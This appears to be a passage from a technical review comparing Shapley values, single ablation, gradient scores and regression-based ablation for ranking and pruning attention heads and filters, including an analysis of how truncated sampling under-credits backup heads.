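On SqueezeNet, a network with 2,976 filters, the bandit rule needed 8.7% of the samples that plain sampling needed, and the two sets of values had a rank correlation of 0.988. This is good evidence that the bandit rule preserves the ranking, at least in a network of that kind. Computing the values for Inception-v3 still took 21 hours on 100 machines, while neuron conductance, a gradient-based score, took 19 hours on the same cluster. Ghorbani and Zou used single ablation as a baseline only when they removed the filters that mattered most for particular image classes. Shapley values did better overall in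 that test.

### The version for attention heads

Held and Yang adapted this algorithm to XLM-R and changed both shortcuts. They used the value function described earlier, with 512 development examples for each language.

Held and Yang stop removing heads in each order once fewer than half remain, regardless of the model's accuracy at that point. They chose this rule to avoid tuning a performance threshold for each dataset, and they acknowledge that it biases the scores towards a head's effect when most of the network is present.

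Their stopping rule uses the empirical Bernstein bound, a confidence interval that narrows faster when the measurements vary little. After $t$ measurements with average $\hat\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma_t$, the interval extends a distance $w_t$ on either side of $\hat\mu$:

$$w_t = \sqrt{\frac{2\ell}{t}}\;\sigma_t + \frac{3\ell R}{t}, \qquad \ell = \ln\frac{3}{\delta}.$$

The interval contains the true mean with probability at least $1-\delta$, and $R$ is the assumed range of the measurements. Held and Yang set $R = 1$ and $\delta = 0.1$, which gives $w_t = 2.61\,\sigma_t/\sqrt{t} + 10.2/t$. They stop sampling a head when $w_t$ is smaller than $|\hat\mu|$, because the interval then excludes zero and the head's sign is settled. Their 2022 preprint used a one-sided rule that stopped sampling a head only once it was probably not harmful.

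Knowing the sign of each head's Shapley value is enough to pick out harmful heads for pruning, but it is much less useful for ranking the helpful ones. Sampling can stop for one head at an estimate of 0.02, with an interval from just above 0 to just below 0.04, and for another at 0.03 with an even wider interval, so their order may be wrong. Ghorbani and Zou's rule similarly separates the top 100 from the rest without settling the order within either group.

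A typical head also needs many measurements to satisfy the rule. XLM-R scored 84.1% on the English version of XNLI, a three-way task about whether one sentence follows from another. If the model with no heads performs at chance, the 144 Shapley values add up to about 0.51 and average about 0.0035. The term $10.2/t$ alone exceeds that average until the head has about 2,900 measurements, even if every measurement is identical. Heads with values near zero might never meet the condition. Ghorbani and Zou found a similar bound pessimistic in practice, so the guarantee may be stricter than necessary.

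Sampling more orders of the heads cannot correct for a small set of examples. An average value of 0.0035 corresponds to fewer than two of the 512 examples, so a different 512 could easily change the ranking of many middling heads. *MeClear* proves its sampling guarantee only for the value function measured on a fixed dataset, so the guarantee does not cover error from the choice of examples.

This problem is greater in *Linguistically Grounded Analysis of Language Models using Shapley Head Values* (Fekete and Bjerva, 2024), which applies the same method to BERT and RoBERTa, also with 144 heads each. Fekete and Bjerva computed separate scores for 67 grammatical constructions from 100 sentence pairs each, so a single pair changes accuracy by one percentage point. They warn that truncation and sampling add uncertainty, and that zero ablation has the familiar problem of the zeros doing damage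 of their own. This damage is probably worse here than in single ablation, because about 70 heads are zero at once late in a truncated order. Neither pair of researchers included single ablation as a baseline.

### The cost compared with single ablation

Held and Yang report that computing their Shapley values took about $3.27 \times 10^{16}$ floating-point operations (FLOPs), roughly 98 times the $3.33 \times 10^{14}$ needed for the gradient score of Michel and colleagues. The Shapley computation took several days on a single graphics card.

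They give no figure for single ablation, but the methods can be compared by counting evaluations. Single ablation of 144 heads takes 145 evaluations, about the same as one full order or two truncated ones. A Shapley estimate from 1,000 full orders therefore takes about 1,000 times as many evaluations as single ablation on the same examples, and one from 1,000 truncated orders takes about 500 times as many.

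The FLOP figures are hard to convert into evaluations. Suppose the gradient score took one forward and one backward pass over the same 512 examples, and the backward pass used twice as much compute as the forward pass. The Shapley FLOPs would then cover only about 295 evaluations, or four truncated orders. But with $R = 1$, the Bernstein rule needs at least eleven measurements of each head before it can stop sampling that head. The two figures must therefore cover different amounts of data, so their ratio of 98 doesn't show how much more compute Shapley values need than single ablation.

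To save computation, Held and Yang suggest using the gradient score to shortlist the heads that affect the output and computing Shapley values only for those. They accept that this may miss some harmful heads. The shortcut would work poorly for finding backup heads, because the gradient score is computed on the intact model, where a dormant backup has little effect.

### What truncation does to backups

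Neither Held and Yang nor Fekete and Bjerva examine how truncation affects backup heads, but a short calculation gives a good idea. Take a backup that acts only when all three of its primaries are gone, as a simplified version of the backups in the IOI circuit. Let $x$ be the fraction of heads already removed when the backup's turn comes. In a random order $x$ is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. Each primary is already gone with probability $x$, so all three are gone with probability $x^3$, and the average over all orders is

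$$\int_0^1 x^3\,dx = \frac{1}{4}.$$

In those orders, 80% of the heads are already gone on average. Truncation at half keeps only the measurements with $x$ below 1/2, and among these the share is

$$2\int_0^{1/2} x^3\,dx = \frac{1}{32}.$$

For exactly 144 heads it is about 1/33. The same calculation for fewer primaries gives:

| Primaries that must be gone | Share of measurements, full orders | Heads already removed | Share of measurements, truncated orders | Heads already removed |
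|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 67% | 1/4 | 33% |
| 2 | 1/3 | 75% | 1/12 | 38% |
| 3 | 1/4 | 80% | 1/32 | 40% |

With three primaries, truncation cuts the backup's score by a factor of eight relative to a head that always contributes. A backup that contributes 2.0 when it acts would score 0.5 from full orders and about 0.06 from truncated ones. Recording zeros for the skipped steps, as Ghorbani and Zou do, would halve every head's score without changing the ranking.

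Truncation moves the score from the Shapley value toward the single-ablation score at $t = 1$, because it averages the polynomial $g_i(t)$ over $t$ from 1/2 to 1 instead of from 0 to 1. If P, B and C belong to a large model whose other heads don't interact with them, truncation lowers P's score from 1.5 to 1.0 and B's from 1.0 to 0.5. B then ties with C, the minor head that ranks below it on the full Shapley value.

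Documented backups are less extreme because they do something in the intact model. Gong and colleagues measured the direct contribution of backup head 10.6 to the IOI answer as 0.07 in the intact model and 0.21 after removing the three primaries. If its marginal contribution were 0.21 whenever all three primaries were missing and 0.07 otherwise, full orders would give it about 0.105 and truncated orders about 0.074, barely more than the original 0.07.

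The problem is worse if backups also cover for each other. *ObserverBench* (2026), a benchmark for predicting the effects of interventions, uses the same grouping of three primaries and eight backups. If all eleven were interchangeable, removing one would do harm only when the other ten were already gone. That happens in 1 of 11 full orders, but in fewer than 1 in 11,000 truncated measurements. The real circuit lies somewhere between these two cases.

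### A broken model or an idle backup

Truncation may be less of a problem for finding backups than these figures suggest, because a backup can work only if the heads that supply its information still work. In the IOI circuit, at least some of the backups probably rely on the four S-inhibition heads, as the name-movers do.

Suppose the backup head needs all four S-inhibition heads to be active and all three primary heads to be removed. Full orders meet both conditions in 1 of 280 measurements, and truncated orders in about 1 of 220. Truncation does slightly better per measurement in this case because most of the measurements it skips are of a model too damaged for the backup to have a visible effect. If any one S-inhibition head is enough, full orders do better, meeting the conditions in 1 of 8 measurements, compared with about 1 of 33 for truncated orders.

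Whether truncation hides backups therefore depends on how much of the model the backups need, which is usually unknown before the analysis. Full orders often remove all three primaries, but by then most of the model is gone too, while truncated orders leave more of the model intact but rarely remove all three. Sampling more orders reduces the noise in either estimate but doesn't change the mix of coalitions each one averages. Regression methods that fit scores to random joint ablations involve the same choice, since the researcher has to decide what fraction of heads to remove.

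Held and Yang's truncated estimates gave a better pruning order than plain sampling on average, which is some indirect evidence for using truncation in pruning. But their version also included the bandit rule, so the improvement could come from less noise instead of a better choice of coalitions. They didn't test whether either version finds backups. Gong and colleagues avoid the problem by removing known primaries and leaving the rest of the model intact, which is far more efficient than waiting for a random order that does the same.

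### What the value function measures

The Shapley values that sampling estimates depend on the value function the researcher chooses. When Ghorbani and Zou replaced accuracy with the success rate of an adversarial attack minus accuracy on clean images, the new filter ranking had a correlation of only 0.3 with the old one, even though both rankings came from removing filters and measuring the network's performance.

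Bouchaffra (2026), in *A Game-Theoretic Free Energy Analysis of Higher-Order Synergy in Attention Heads*, computes a score called a Shapley value without removing any heads. He records which position each head attends to most at each step, over 500 GSM8K problems. The value of a coalition is the joint entropy of these records, a measure of how varied they are. The score for head $i$ is

$$\phi_i = H_i + \frac{1}{2}\sum_{j \ne i} I(i;j),$$

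where $H_i$ is the head's own entropy and $I(i;j)$ is its mutual information with another head in the same layer, meaning how much one record reveals about the other. Interactions among three or more heads are left out.

This formula does not include task performance. A head that always attends to the first token has zero entropy and scores zero, even if the model fails without it, while a head whose attention varies a lot scores high even if its output has little effect on later layers.

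The formula isn't the Shapley value of the entropy game either. The general definition of an interaction makes the pair term $H_{ij} - H_i - H_j$, which equals $-I(i;j)$, but Bouchaffra gives the mutual information a plus sign. An appendix derives the value as minus the entropy, which would make the pair term positive but the single-head term negative, so the two terms should have opposite signs in either case. The error overvalues redundant heads. Two identical heads with entropy $H$ should get $H/2$ each, but the published formula gives them $1.5H$ each, more than an independent head with the same entropy.

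The entropy estimates also have a problem. Bouchaffra reports mutual information of about 6.215 for nearly every pair of heads in BERT's first layer and interprets this as uniform redundancy. The value probably reflects the sample size more than anything about BERT, because 6.215 is the natural logarithm of 500, the number of examples. The estimate equals exactly this logarithm when every example produces a different record for every head, whether or not the heads are related.

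Bouchaffra tested the score by pruning GPT-2. Removing the lowest-scoring 20% of heads raised perplexity, a measure of prediction error, from 28.4 to 33.4, compared with about 38.0 for random removal. When less than about 12% of heads were removed, random removal was sometimes better. Random removal was the only baseline, so the experiment doesn't show how the score compares with single ablation or with a Shapley value based on performance.

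*Gradient-Stable Attention Heads Signal LLM Correctness* (2026) uses the correct Shapley formula for a different purpose. It trains a classifier to predict whether a language model's answer is right, using measurements of the model's attention heads, then computes Shapley values for the classifier's inputs. Leaving out a head here means hiding its measurement from the classifier while the language model runs as usual. A high score means the head's activity helps predict a correct answer, which can be true even if the model doesn't need that head.

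## Pruning tests of Shapley, gradient and single-ablation rankings

Nobody knows the true importance of every head in a model, so researchers often judge a ranking by pruning with it. They remove heads one at a time, from lowest score to highest, and measure performance after each removal. If $R_k$ is the set of the $k$ lowest-scoring heads, this gives a curve of $v(N \setminus R_k)$ against $k$. A better ranking keeps the curve high for longer. Performance should be measured on examples that weren't used to compute the scores, because otherwise a ranking can look better than it is by fitting quirks of the scoring examples.

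The test measures joint effects, because ten heads are missing at once by the tenth step. In terms of interactions, removing a set $R$ costs

$$v(N) - v(N \setminus R) = \sum_{T \cap R \neq \emptyset} m(T).$$

An interaction disappears as soon as any one of its members does. Adding up the scores of the removed heads gives a different figure. The single-ablation sum counts an interaction once for every member removed, and the Shapley sum counts it in proportion to the share of members removed. The earlier examples show the difference, with P and its backup B as one pair and X and Y, which work only together, as the other:

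| Heads removed | Actual loss | Sum of single-ablation scores | Sum of Shapley values |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | 0 | 0 | 1.0 |
| P and B | 2.5 | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| X | 2.0 | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| X and Y | 2.0 | 4.0 | 2.0 |

Single ablation gives the exact effect of removing the first head, and the sum of Shapley values gives the exact effect of pruning once all the heads in an interacting group are gone. Most of a pruning curve lies between these two points, so the theory doesn't determine which ranking prunes better.

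### What a good pruning order can hide

A ranking can score well on a pruning test and still be a poor guide to how the model works, because a pruned model needs only one working copy of each mechanism. If a ranking put all eight backup heads in the IOI circuit at the bottom, pruning them first would do little harm while the name-movers were still active. The ranking would score well even though it marked the backups as useless.

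Removing heads from the top of the list is a better test of whether a ranking accounts for backups. In the earlier example of P, B and C, the full model is worth 3.0. Removing the top two heads in the Shapley ranking, P and then B, leaves 0.5. Single ablation ranks P and C equal first, and removing them leaves 2.0 because B takes over from P. Removing the top heads therefore does less damage when the ranking misses backups.

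A head's rank also depends on the value that replaces its output. Deleting a head is the same as setting its output to zero (zero ablation), so a head can rank high because of its average output alone.

### Single ablation against gradient scores

Michel and colleagues ran the test on their translation model and on BERT, removing 10% of the heads at each step. Their gradient score treats the gate $\xi_h$ as a number that can vary continuously, and measures how strongly the loss $\mathcal{L}$ (the prediction error that training minimises) responds to it:

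$$I_h = \mathbb{E}_x\left|\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}(x)}{\partial \xi_h}\right|.$$

One forward and one backward pass give this derivative for every head. They took its absolute value on each example so that examples where a head helps would not cancel those where it hurts. They then rescaled the scores within each layer.

Pruning heads in this order removed about 20% of the heads in the translation model and 40% of those in BERT without a noticeable loss in performance. Performance dropped sharply after that. In the translation model, the encoder-decoder heads, which connect the output to the source sentence, were the most sensitive to pruning. Translation broke down once more than 60% of them were removed, whereas the model still reached BLEU scores of around 30 when either kind of self-attention kept only 20% of its heads.

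Michel and colleagues also pruned heads in the order of their single-ablation scores, the change in BLEU or accuracy when each head was removed alone. The gradient order did better. The comparison favored single ablation in one respect, because its scores came from the same examples as the pruning curves, which is presumably why they call it an "oracle" score. The gradient scores for the translation model came from test sets from other years.

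The gradient score also ignores joint effects, so the result isn't evidence for joint ablation. The score is a linear estimate of how much each example's loss would change if one head's gate closed and every other head stayed active.

Measurement noise is a more likely explanation. Only 8 of the 96 encoder heads changed BLEU significantly when removed alone, so the order of the other 88 may be largely random. The loss also reflects small shifts in the model's confidence that BLEU and accuracy don't capture. Rescaling within layers may have helped too, by stopping any one layer from losing most of its heads. The experiment changed all of these at once, so it can't separate their effects.

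Hao, Dong and colleagues (2020), in *Self-Attention Attribution*, repeated the comparison with a third score. They used BERT, again with 144 heads, on four classification tasks. Their attribution score raises the attention weights $A$ of a whole layer from zero to full strength and adds up the gradient of the model's output $F$, the probability of the correct answer, along the way:

$$\mathrm{Attr}_h(A) = A_h \odot \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F(\alpha A)}{\partial A_h}\, d\alpha.$$

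Here $A_h$ is head $h$'s table of attention weights, and $\odot$ multiplies matching entries. The integral was approximated in 20 steps. A head's importance is the average over examples of the largest entry in its attribution table.

Hao and colleagues used 200 held-out examples to score heads by attribution, by gradient, and by the change in accuracy when a single head is ablated. Pruning by attribution worked much better than pruning by the change in accuracy, and about as well as pruning by gradient. But on MNLI, a three-way task like XNLI, accuracy with a tenth of the heads left was roughly 60% when pruning by attribution and about 40% when pruning by gradient.

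Unlike the gradient score, attribution contains some joint information. The factor $\alpha$ scales every head in the layer together, so the gradient at $\alpha = 0.5$ describes a head's effect when the other heads in its layer are at half strength. Averaging over $\alpha$ loosely resembles averaging $g_i(t)$ over $t$ to get the Shapley value, but the other layers stay intact, and taking the largest entry discards the rest of the head's effect. The lead on MNLI would make sense if joint information matters most when few heads are left, but it is one point on one dataset.

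The single-ablation baseline was again weak. With 200 examples, accuracy can only change in steps of half a percentage point, so many of the 144 heads probably had identical scores or differed by only one or two answers. A single-ablation ranking based on the loss would have been a fairer comparison.

### Removing the top filters of an image network

Ghorbani and Zou removed filters from Inception-v3 in order of Shapley value, highest first. Removing the top 10 lowered overall accuracy from 74% to 38%, and removing the top 20 lowered it to 8%. With the top 30 of 17,216 filters removed, the network did no better than chance. Removing 20 random filters had no effect. When they ranked filters by neuron conductance instead, they had to remove about twice as many to do the same damage as removing the top 30 by Shapley value.

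Random filters and conductance were the only baselines in this test. Single-filter removal was a baseline in a separate test on four image classes (carousel, zebra, police van and dumbbell). The value function was the share of a class's images that the network recognised, and Ghorbani and Zou first set aside the 20% of filters that contributed most to overall accuracy. Removing up to 40 of the remaining filters by Shapley value reduced recognition of the class more, overall, than removing them by the size of their weights, the size of their responses or the damage from removing each one alone.

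Ghorbani and Zou compared Shapley values directly with single ablation, but on filters instead of heads. They computed the Shapley values for each class on only 25 images and tested on 25 others. If the single-filter scores came from the same 25 images, they could only be multiples of 4 percentage points, and most were probably exactly zero. A Shapley value averages many such measurements with different filters missing, so it can separate filters that tie under single ablation. Part of its advantage could therefore come from finer resolution, even if no filter backs up another.

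The shape of a pruning curve also depends on how redundant the network is. Ghorbani and Zou trained a second SqueezeNet with dropout on its filters to encourage redundancy. They could remove almost half of its filters, starting with the lowest-scoring, before performance dropped much. The Shapley values in this network were closer to zero, as expected if redundant filters share the credit. The network also tolerated losing its top filters better than the first one did, but its performance still collapsed when 30 of them were removed.

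### Pruning multilingual heads by Shapley value

Held and Yang fine-tuned XLM-R on English examples only, then tried to improve it in other languages by removing attention heads. For each language, they computed the heads' Shapley values on 512 development examples, removed every head whose value was reliably negative, and measured accuracy on a separate test set. For comparison, they removed the same number of heads either at random (averaged over ten draws) or from the bottom of the gradient ranking.

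| Accuracy (%) | Unpruned | Random | Gradient | Shapley |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XNLI, average of 15 languages | 73.6 | 70.1 | 74.1 | 75.2 |
| XNLI, Greek | 75.4 | 71.3 | 72.8 | 76.3 |
| XNLI, Chinese | 73.5 | 70.8 | 77.2 | 77.2 |
| Part-of-speech tagging, Chinese | 50.2 | 55.3 | 48.9 | 62.6 |

On XNLI, pruning by Shapley values removed between four and nine heads per language and raised accuracy in all 15 languages. The average gain was 1.59 points, from 0.37 in Swahili to 3.78 in Chinese, and 12 of the 15 gains were statistically significant. Pruning by gradient score raised accuracy by about 0.4 points on average, calculated from the published results for each language. It matched Shapley pruning in Chinese and Hindi but lowered accuracy substantially in Greek.

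Results were more uneven for part-of-speech tagging, which labels each word as a noun, a verb and so on. In 7 of the 13 languages no head had a reliably negative value, so the method changed nothing. The other six gained 3.4 points on average, mostly because of Chinese, where accuracy rose from 50.2% to 62.6% after the method removed 18 heads. The remaining five gained about 1.6 points on average.

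Even the Chinese gain isn't entirely due to the ranking. Removing 18 random heads produced about two-fifths of the improvement, raising accuracy to 55.3%. This result, from Held and Yang's own table, contradicts their statement that random pruning has no effect or does harm on both tasks. Their 2022 preprint and published paper report the same pruning figures.

The XNLI gains seem to depend on a few heads. When Held and Yang removed the four heads with negative Shapley values in English from the model in every language, the average gain was again about 1.6 points. They attribute much of this to the fifth head in layer six, which was among the two most harmful heads in every language except Swahili. This method does not work for part-of-speech tagging, where no head had a negative value in English.

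These experiments test only the very bottom of the ranking. To test the rest, Held and Yang removed heads in order on XNLI until none were left. The model performed better than the unpruned one through the first six removals. Averaged over all levels of pruning, their Shapley ranking beat the gradient ranking by 0.6 points and random removal by 5.8. Its lead was largest with 44% of the heads left, at 12.2 points over the gradient ranking and 20.9 over random removal. The gradient ranking did better once more than 80% of the heads were gone, although neither was much above chance by then.

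The 12.2-point lead is not typical of the curve as a whole. If the Shapley ranking had led by an average of six points over a tenth of the curve and tied everywhere else, its overall lead would already be 0.6 points. So the large lead was either very brief or offset by losses elsewhere.

Truncation may partly explain why the Shapley ranking does worse when many heads are pruned. The truncated orders never reach heavily pruned models, so the Shapley scores contain no information about them. But the gradient scores are computed on the intact model and also lack this information, so truncation can't be the whole explanation.

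In the same experiment, plain permutation sampling of Shapley values finished about 1.0 point behind the gradient score and, on average, 1.6 points behind Held and Yang's truncated bandit version. The truncated version could have done better because its estimates were less noisy. But truncation also moves the score towards single ablation, and if that shift helped, single ablation itself might have pruned well.

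Held and Yang did not test a single-ablation ranking, so their results can't show that pruning attention heads by Shapley value works better than pruning them by single ablation.

### The benefit of a sign and the benefit of averaging

The Shapley ranking differs from the gradient ranking in at least two ways. It gives harmful heads negative scores, as single ablation also does, and it averages over many coalitions of heads.

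The sign of the score alone could explain much of the result. A harmful head often has a large gradient because the loss responds strongly when its gate moves, so the gradient ranking places it near the top and pruning removes it late. A signed score places it at the bottom, so pruning removes it first. This fits the early part of the curve, where only Held and Yang's method found strongly harmful heads.

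Single ablation can also find harmful heads. In the translation model of Michel and colleagues, removing any one of four encoder heads significantly raised BLEU, by 0.15 to 0.24. Held and Yang write that their pruning procedure works with any signed importance score. Adding single ablation to their tests would have taken very little computation compared with estimating Shapley values.

With 512 examples, single ablation might have identified only the most harmful heads. If removing a head changes ten of the 512 answers, some for the better and some for the worse, the net change in accuracy has a standard error of about 0.6 percentage points. An apparent gain of half a point could therefore easily be chance. A head like the fifth in layer six might still stand out. For heads with smaller effects, the Shapley estimate has the advantage of being based on the same examples under many different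 ablations.

Averaging over coalitions can identify redundant harmful heads that single ablation misses. Suppose heads E and F spread the same misleading information, which lowers accuracy by one point whether one or both are active. Removing either head alone changes nothing because the other continues to do the harm, much as a backup head compensates when a primary head is removed. Single ablation therefore scores both at zero. The Shapley value of each is $-0.5$, so a rule that removes heads with negative Shapley values removes both and recovers the point.

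Neither score does better in the opposite case, where G and H do harm only in combination and removing either one recovers the full point. Single ablation scores each head at $-1.0$ and the Shapley value scores each at $-0.5$, so both rules remove both heads. The second removal gains nothing and loses whatever else that head was contributing.

It isn't known which pattern is more common in XLM-R. The improvement from random removal in Chinese suggests that the harm there is spread over many heads. If so, a joint score could have a real advantage, but testing this would require a single-ablation ranking with the same examples and accuracy measure.

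Ghorbani and Zou repaired a SqueezeNet that identified gender from photographs by removing the filters with the most negative Shapley values. The value function was the network's performance on a set of faces balanced by gender and race. On the half of the set kept for testing, accuracy rose from 84.9% to 91.7% overall and from 54.7% to 81.9% for black women. Removing filters by conductance instead raised overall accuracy to 88.7% and took 105 removals, many more than the Shapley ranking needed. The test had no single-filter baseline, so it too leaves open how many of the harmful filters single ablation would have found.

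### Pruning studies from 2025 and 2026

Recent pruning papers tend to use either Shapley values or single ablation, often on different components. *Efficient Shapley Value-based Non-Uniform Pruning of Large Language Models* (2025) computes Shapley values for whole layers of LLaMA and OPT models, not for heads, and compares the result with five other pruning methods. *ProxySPEX* (2025) prunes heads, 96 at a time, using scores fitted to random joint ablations. Bouchaffra compares his entropy score only with random pruning. The heads it removes at 5% pruning are also removed at 10% and 20%, as they would be under any fixed ranking, but he takes this as a sign of stability.

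*Pruning via Causal Attribution Preserves Reasoning Performance in Large Language Models* (2026) uses single ablation, scoring each head by the increase in loss when that head alone is set to zero. The scores guide the pruning of individual weights, not the deletion of whole heads. Removing a head occasionally causes an enormous loss on a few examples, so the paper uses the median loss for the ablated model and the mean loss for the intact one.

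This is a sensible way to reduce noise in a ranking, since every head has the same intact mean subtracted from its score, but it makes the sign of the score unreliable. Losses usually have a long upper tail, which puts their median below their mean, so a head that does nothing could receive a negative score. A method like that of Held and Yang, which removes all heads with negative scores, would then remove harmless heads.

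Ameen and Vadera (2026), in *Damage-Aware Bandit Pruning for Vision and Language Transformers*, avoid a fixed ranking altogether. They score the candidates again after every removal. If the set $S$ has already gone, the damage from removing head $j$ is

$$d_j(S) = L(S \cup \{j\}) - L(S),$$

where $L(S)$ is the loss with the heads in $S$ removed. They measure both terms on the same batch of text, which cancels much of the noise from batch to batch. A bandit algorithm decides which candidates deserve repeated trials, and the one that looks safest to remove goes next. The baselines included random removal, two gradient scores, two scores based on the size of the weights, and a greedy method that also scores heads again after each removal but tries each candidate only once per step.

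The table shows the percentage increase in perplexity on WikiText-2, a set of Wikipedia articles, after removing about 10% of the heads. UCB and Thompson sampling are two rules for choosing which candidate to try next. The gradient column contains the score closest to that of Michel and colleagues.

| Model | Random | Gradient | Greedy | Bandit (UCB) | Bandit (Thompson) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
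| GPT-2 small | 158.9 | 13.4 | 4.7 | 1.3 | 2.1 |
| GPT-2 medium | 13.7 | 8.4 | 7.6 | 1.7 | 0.9 |
| Pythia-410M | 538.3 | 209.5 | 222.1 | 26.6 | 16.5 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 66.1 | 302.3 | 47.8 | 6.8 | 11.2 |

The gradient score did worse than random removal on Qwen2.5-0.5B, so its good results on BERT don't carry over to every model. Rescoring heads after each removal helped the greedy method on GPT-2 small but not on Pythia-410M, where the greedy method did slightly worse than the gradient score. The bandit methods had the same number of trials per step as the greedy method but used them to measure promising heads repeatedly, so their lead suggests that noise is as serious a problem as interactions. But with five runs per method, only 6 of the 28 comparisons with the greedy method that Ameen and Vadera highlight remained significant after correction for multiple testing.

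Ameen and Vadera included neither Shapley values nor a ranking that scores every head once by single ablation, so their experiment doesn't show how much repeated scoring adds. In principle, repeated scoring suits pruning better than either fixed ranking because it measures each head in the coalition that the pruning has reached, whereas a Shapley value averages over a vast number of coalitions that the pruning never reaches. It also needs only moderate compute. Removing 14 heads from GPT-2 small with 32 trials per step takes 448 trials, each with one masked and one unmasked measurement on two small batches of text.

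The removal order is less useful for finding a circuit. Removing either a dormant backup head or a head that does nothing causes no damage at first, so pruning can remove either one early. Once the backup head is gone, later steps can't reveal what it would have done.

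## Rankings from many random joint ablations

Some methods remove a random set of components at once, record the model's performance, and repeat this many times with new sets. They then fit a formula that predicts performance from which components are active, and rank the components by the formula's coefficients. By contrast, permutation sampling removes heads one after another, and greedy pruning measures heads again after each removal.

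With $z_i$ as head $i$'s 0-or-1 gate, the simplest formula is linear:

$$v(S) \approx b + \sum_i w_i z_i.$$

Least-squares regression finds the baseline $b$ and the weights $w_i$ that minimize the squared error over all the runs. Every run provides some information about every head, so the method can need surprisingly few runs. A weight's meaning depends on how the researcher draws the random sets.

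### How the sampling determines the score

Suppose each head stays active with probability $t$, independently of the others. With enough runs, $w_i$ settles at the average performance with head $i$ active minus the average performance without it:

$$w_i = \mathbb{E}[v \mid z_i = 1] - \mathbb{E}[v \mid z_i = 0] = g_i(t).$$

This is the polynomial $g_i(t)$ from before, so removing half the heads at random estimates the Banzhaf value, and removing only a few per run estimates something close to the single-ablation score. For the earlier heads P, B and C, the weights would be:

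| Chance that each head stays active | P | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (Banzhaf value) | 1.5 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| 75% | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 95% | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| 98% | 0.54 | 0.04 | 0.5 |
| 100% (single ablation) | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |

Regression can also produce Shapley values. The formula then has to be exact for the intact model and for the model with no heads, and every other coalition gets the weight

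$$\frac{n-1}{\binom{n}{|S|}\,|S|\,(n-|S|)}.$$

Without C, the two one-head coalitions, P and B, are worth 2.5 and 2.0 and have equal weight. The coefficients must add up to 2.5, so least squares subtracts 1.0 from each value, which gives the Shapley values, 1.5 and 1.0. Kernel SHAP, a common tool for explaining individual predictions, works this way, but none of the component studies below uses these weights.

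The Banzhaf and Shapley values are equal in this example because the only interaction involves two heads. They differ when more heads are involved. In GPT-2 small, about 95% of half-and-half samples keep between 60 and 84 of the 144 heads, whereas the Shapley value gives every coalition size the same total weight. For a backup that acts only when all its primaries are gone, the share of measurements that show its effect is:

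| Primaries that must be gone | Shapley | Half the heads removed | 5% removed | 2% removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/20 | 1/50 |
| 2 | 1/3 | 1/4 | 1/400 | 1/2,500 |
| 3 | 1/4 | 1/8 | 1/8,000 | 1/125,000 |

A thousand runs that each remove a random 5% of the heads have only about a 12% chance of including one that removes all three primaries. Removing half the heads removes all three in about 1/8 of runs, but it also breaks much of what the backup relies on. If the backup also needs all four S-inhibition heads, the share of runs that remove the primaries and keep those four is 1/128, which is still higher than the 1/280 for Shapley sampling.

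### COAR and its comparison with leave-one-out

Shah, Ilyas and Mądry (2024), in *Decomposing and Editing Predictions by Modeling Model Computation*, introduce COAR (component attribution via regression), which fits a separate linear formula for each example. The value function is the correct-class margin, which is the logit of the correct class minus the highest logit among the other classes. COAR removes a component by setting its weights to zero.

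Their main experiments use three image classifiers: a ResNet-18, a ResNet-50 and a vision transformer. The components are single filters in the ResNets and single rows of the weight matrices in the transformer, so none is a whole attention head. In the ResNet-50, they removed a random 5% of the 22,720 filters (1,136) at a time, and did this 100,000 times.

To test the formulas, Shah and colleagues drew new random sets and correlated the predicted margins with the actual ones. The baselines were leave-one-out, a gradient approximation to it, and two scores based on integrated gradients. For each baseline, the predicted effect of removing a set was the sum of the individual scores of its members. On the ResNet-50, COAR's predictions had an average correlation of 0.65 with the actual margins, compared with 0.34 for leave-one-out, the best baseline. COAR also did best on the other two image models.

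This is a fairer test of single ablation than the pruning experiments on BERT and the translation model, where many heads had tied or nearly tied scores. A margin changes continuously, so leave-one-out can detect small effects. But Shah and colleagues ran the models at reduced numerical precision, which may obscure the effect of one filter among thousands.

COAR used more than four times as many runs as leave-one-out, which needs one per filter. But Shah and colleagues report that COAR still beat the baselines with between half and a fifth of its original runs. A fifth is 20,000, slightly fewer than leave-one-out needs, so the extra runs don't seem to explain COAR's lead.

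The test does suit COAR in another respect, because the new sets were drawn in the same way as those used for fitting. It measures how well scores predict the total effect of ablating over a thousand filters together, and a regression fitted to such ablations should do well. Scores could rank the right filters at the top and still predict these totals badly, because the totals depend on thousands of small effects. Shah and colleagues don't report how much the COAR and leave-one-out rankings differ.

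Their results confirm that the size of the random sets matters. They fitted some scores on the ResNet-50 by removing 5% of the filters and others by removing 10%. The 5% scores better predicted the effects of small ablations, and the 10% scores better predicted the effects of large ones.

COAR also worked on two language models. For GPT-2, the components were 64,512 weight vectors and the task was predicting the next word of short children's stories. After fitting on 200,000 runs that each removed 2.5% of the components, the average correlation was 0.89 with 1% removed, 0.85 with 2.5% and 0.83 with 5%. For Phi-2, a Microsoft model, the components were blocks of ten weight vectors and the task was answering yes-or-no questions about a passage. The correlations were 0.66, 0.66 and 0.58. Shah and colleagues report no leave-one-out results for either model, so COAR is known to outperform single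 ablation only on image classifiers.

A correlation of 0.85 means that a linear formula accounts for about 72% of the variation between ablations of GPT-2. For the ResNet-50, the figure is about 42%. The remaining variation comes from errors in the estimated weights and from interactions, which a linear formula can't represent.

### Adding interactions to the formula

*SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) fits formulas that include interactions between components, which are the words or sentences of a model's input. In "Her acting never fails to impress", the positive sentiment comes from the double negative "never fails", but a method that scores words separately credits each of the two words with positive sentiment.

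SPEX needs roughly 20,000 runs for an input with 100 features. *ProxySPEX* cuts this about tenfold by assuming that interactions are hierarchical, meaning that a strong interaction in a large group usually comes with strong interactions in its subsets. In tests on film reviews and captioned images, this held for more than 80% of the relevant subsets. The method has three main steps:

1. Remove a random half of the components, on average, and record the output, many times over.
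2. Fit gradient-boosted trees to the results. These are small decision trees added one at a time, each correcting the errors of those before it.
3. Convert the trees into a sum of interaction terms and keep the largest.

The terms take the form

$$v(S) \approx \sum_T (-1)^{|S \cap T|}\, F(T),$$

where $F(T)$ measures how strongly performance depends on whether an even or odd number of the components in $T$ are active. These terms carry the same information as the interactions $m(T)$ but divide it up differently.

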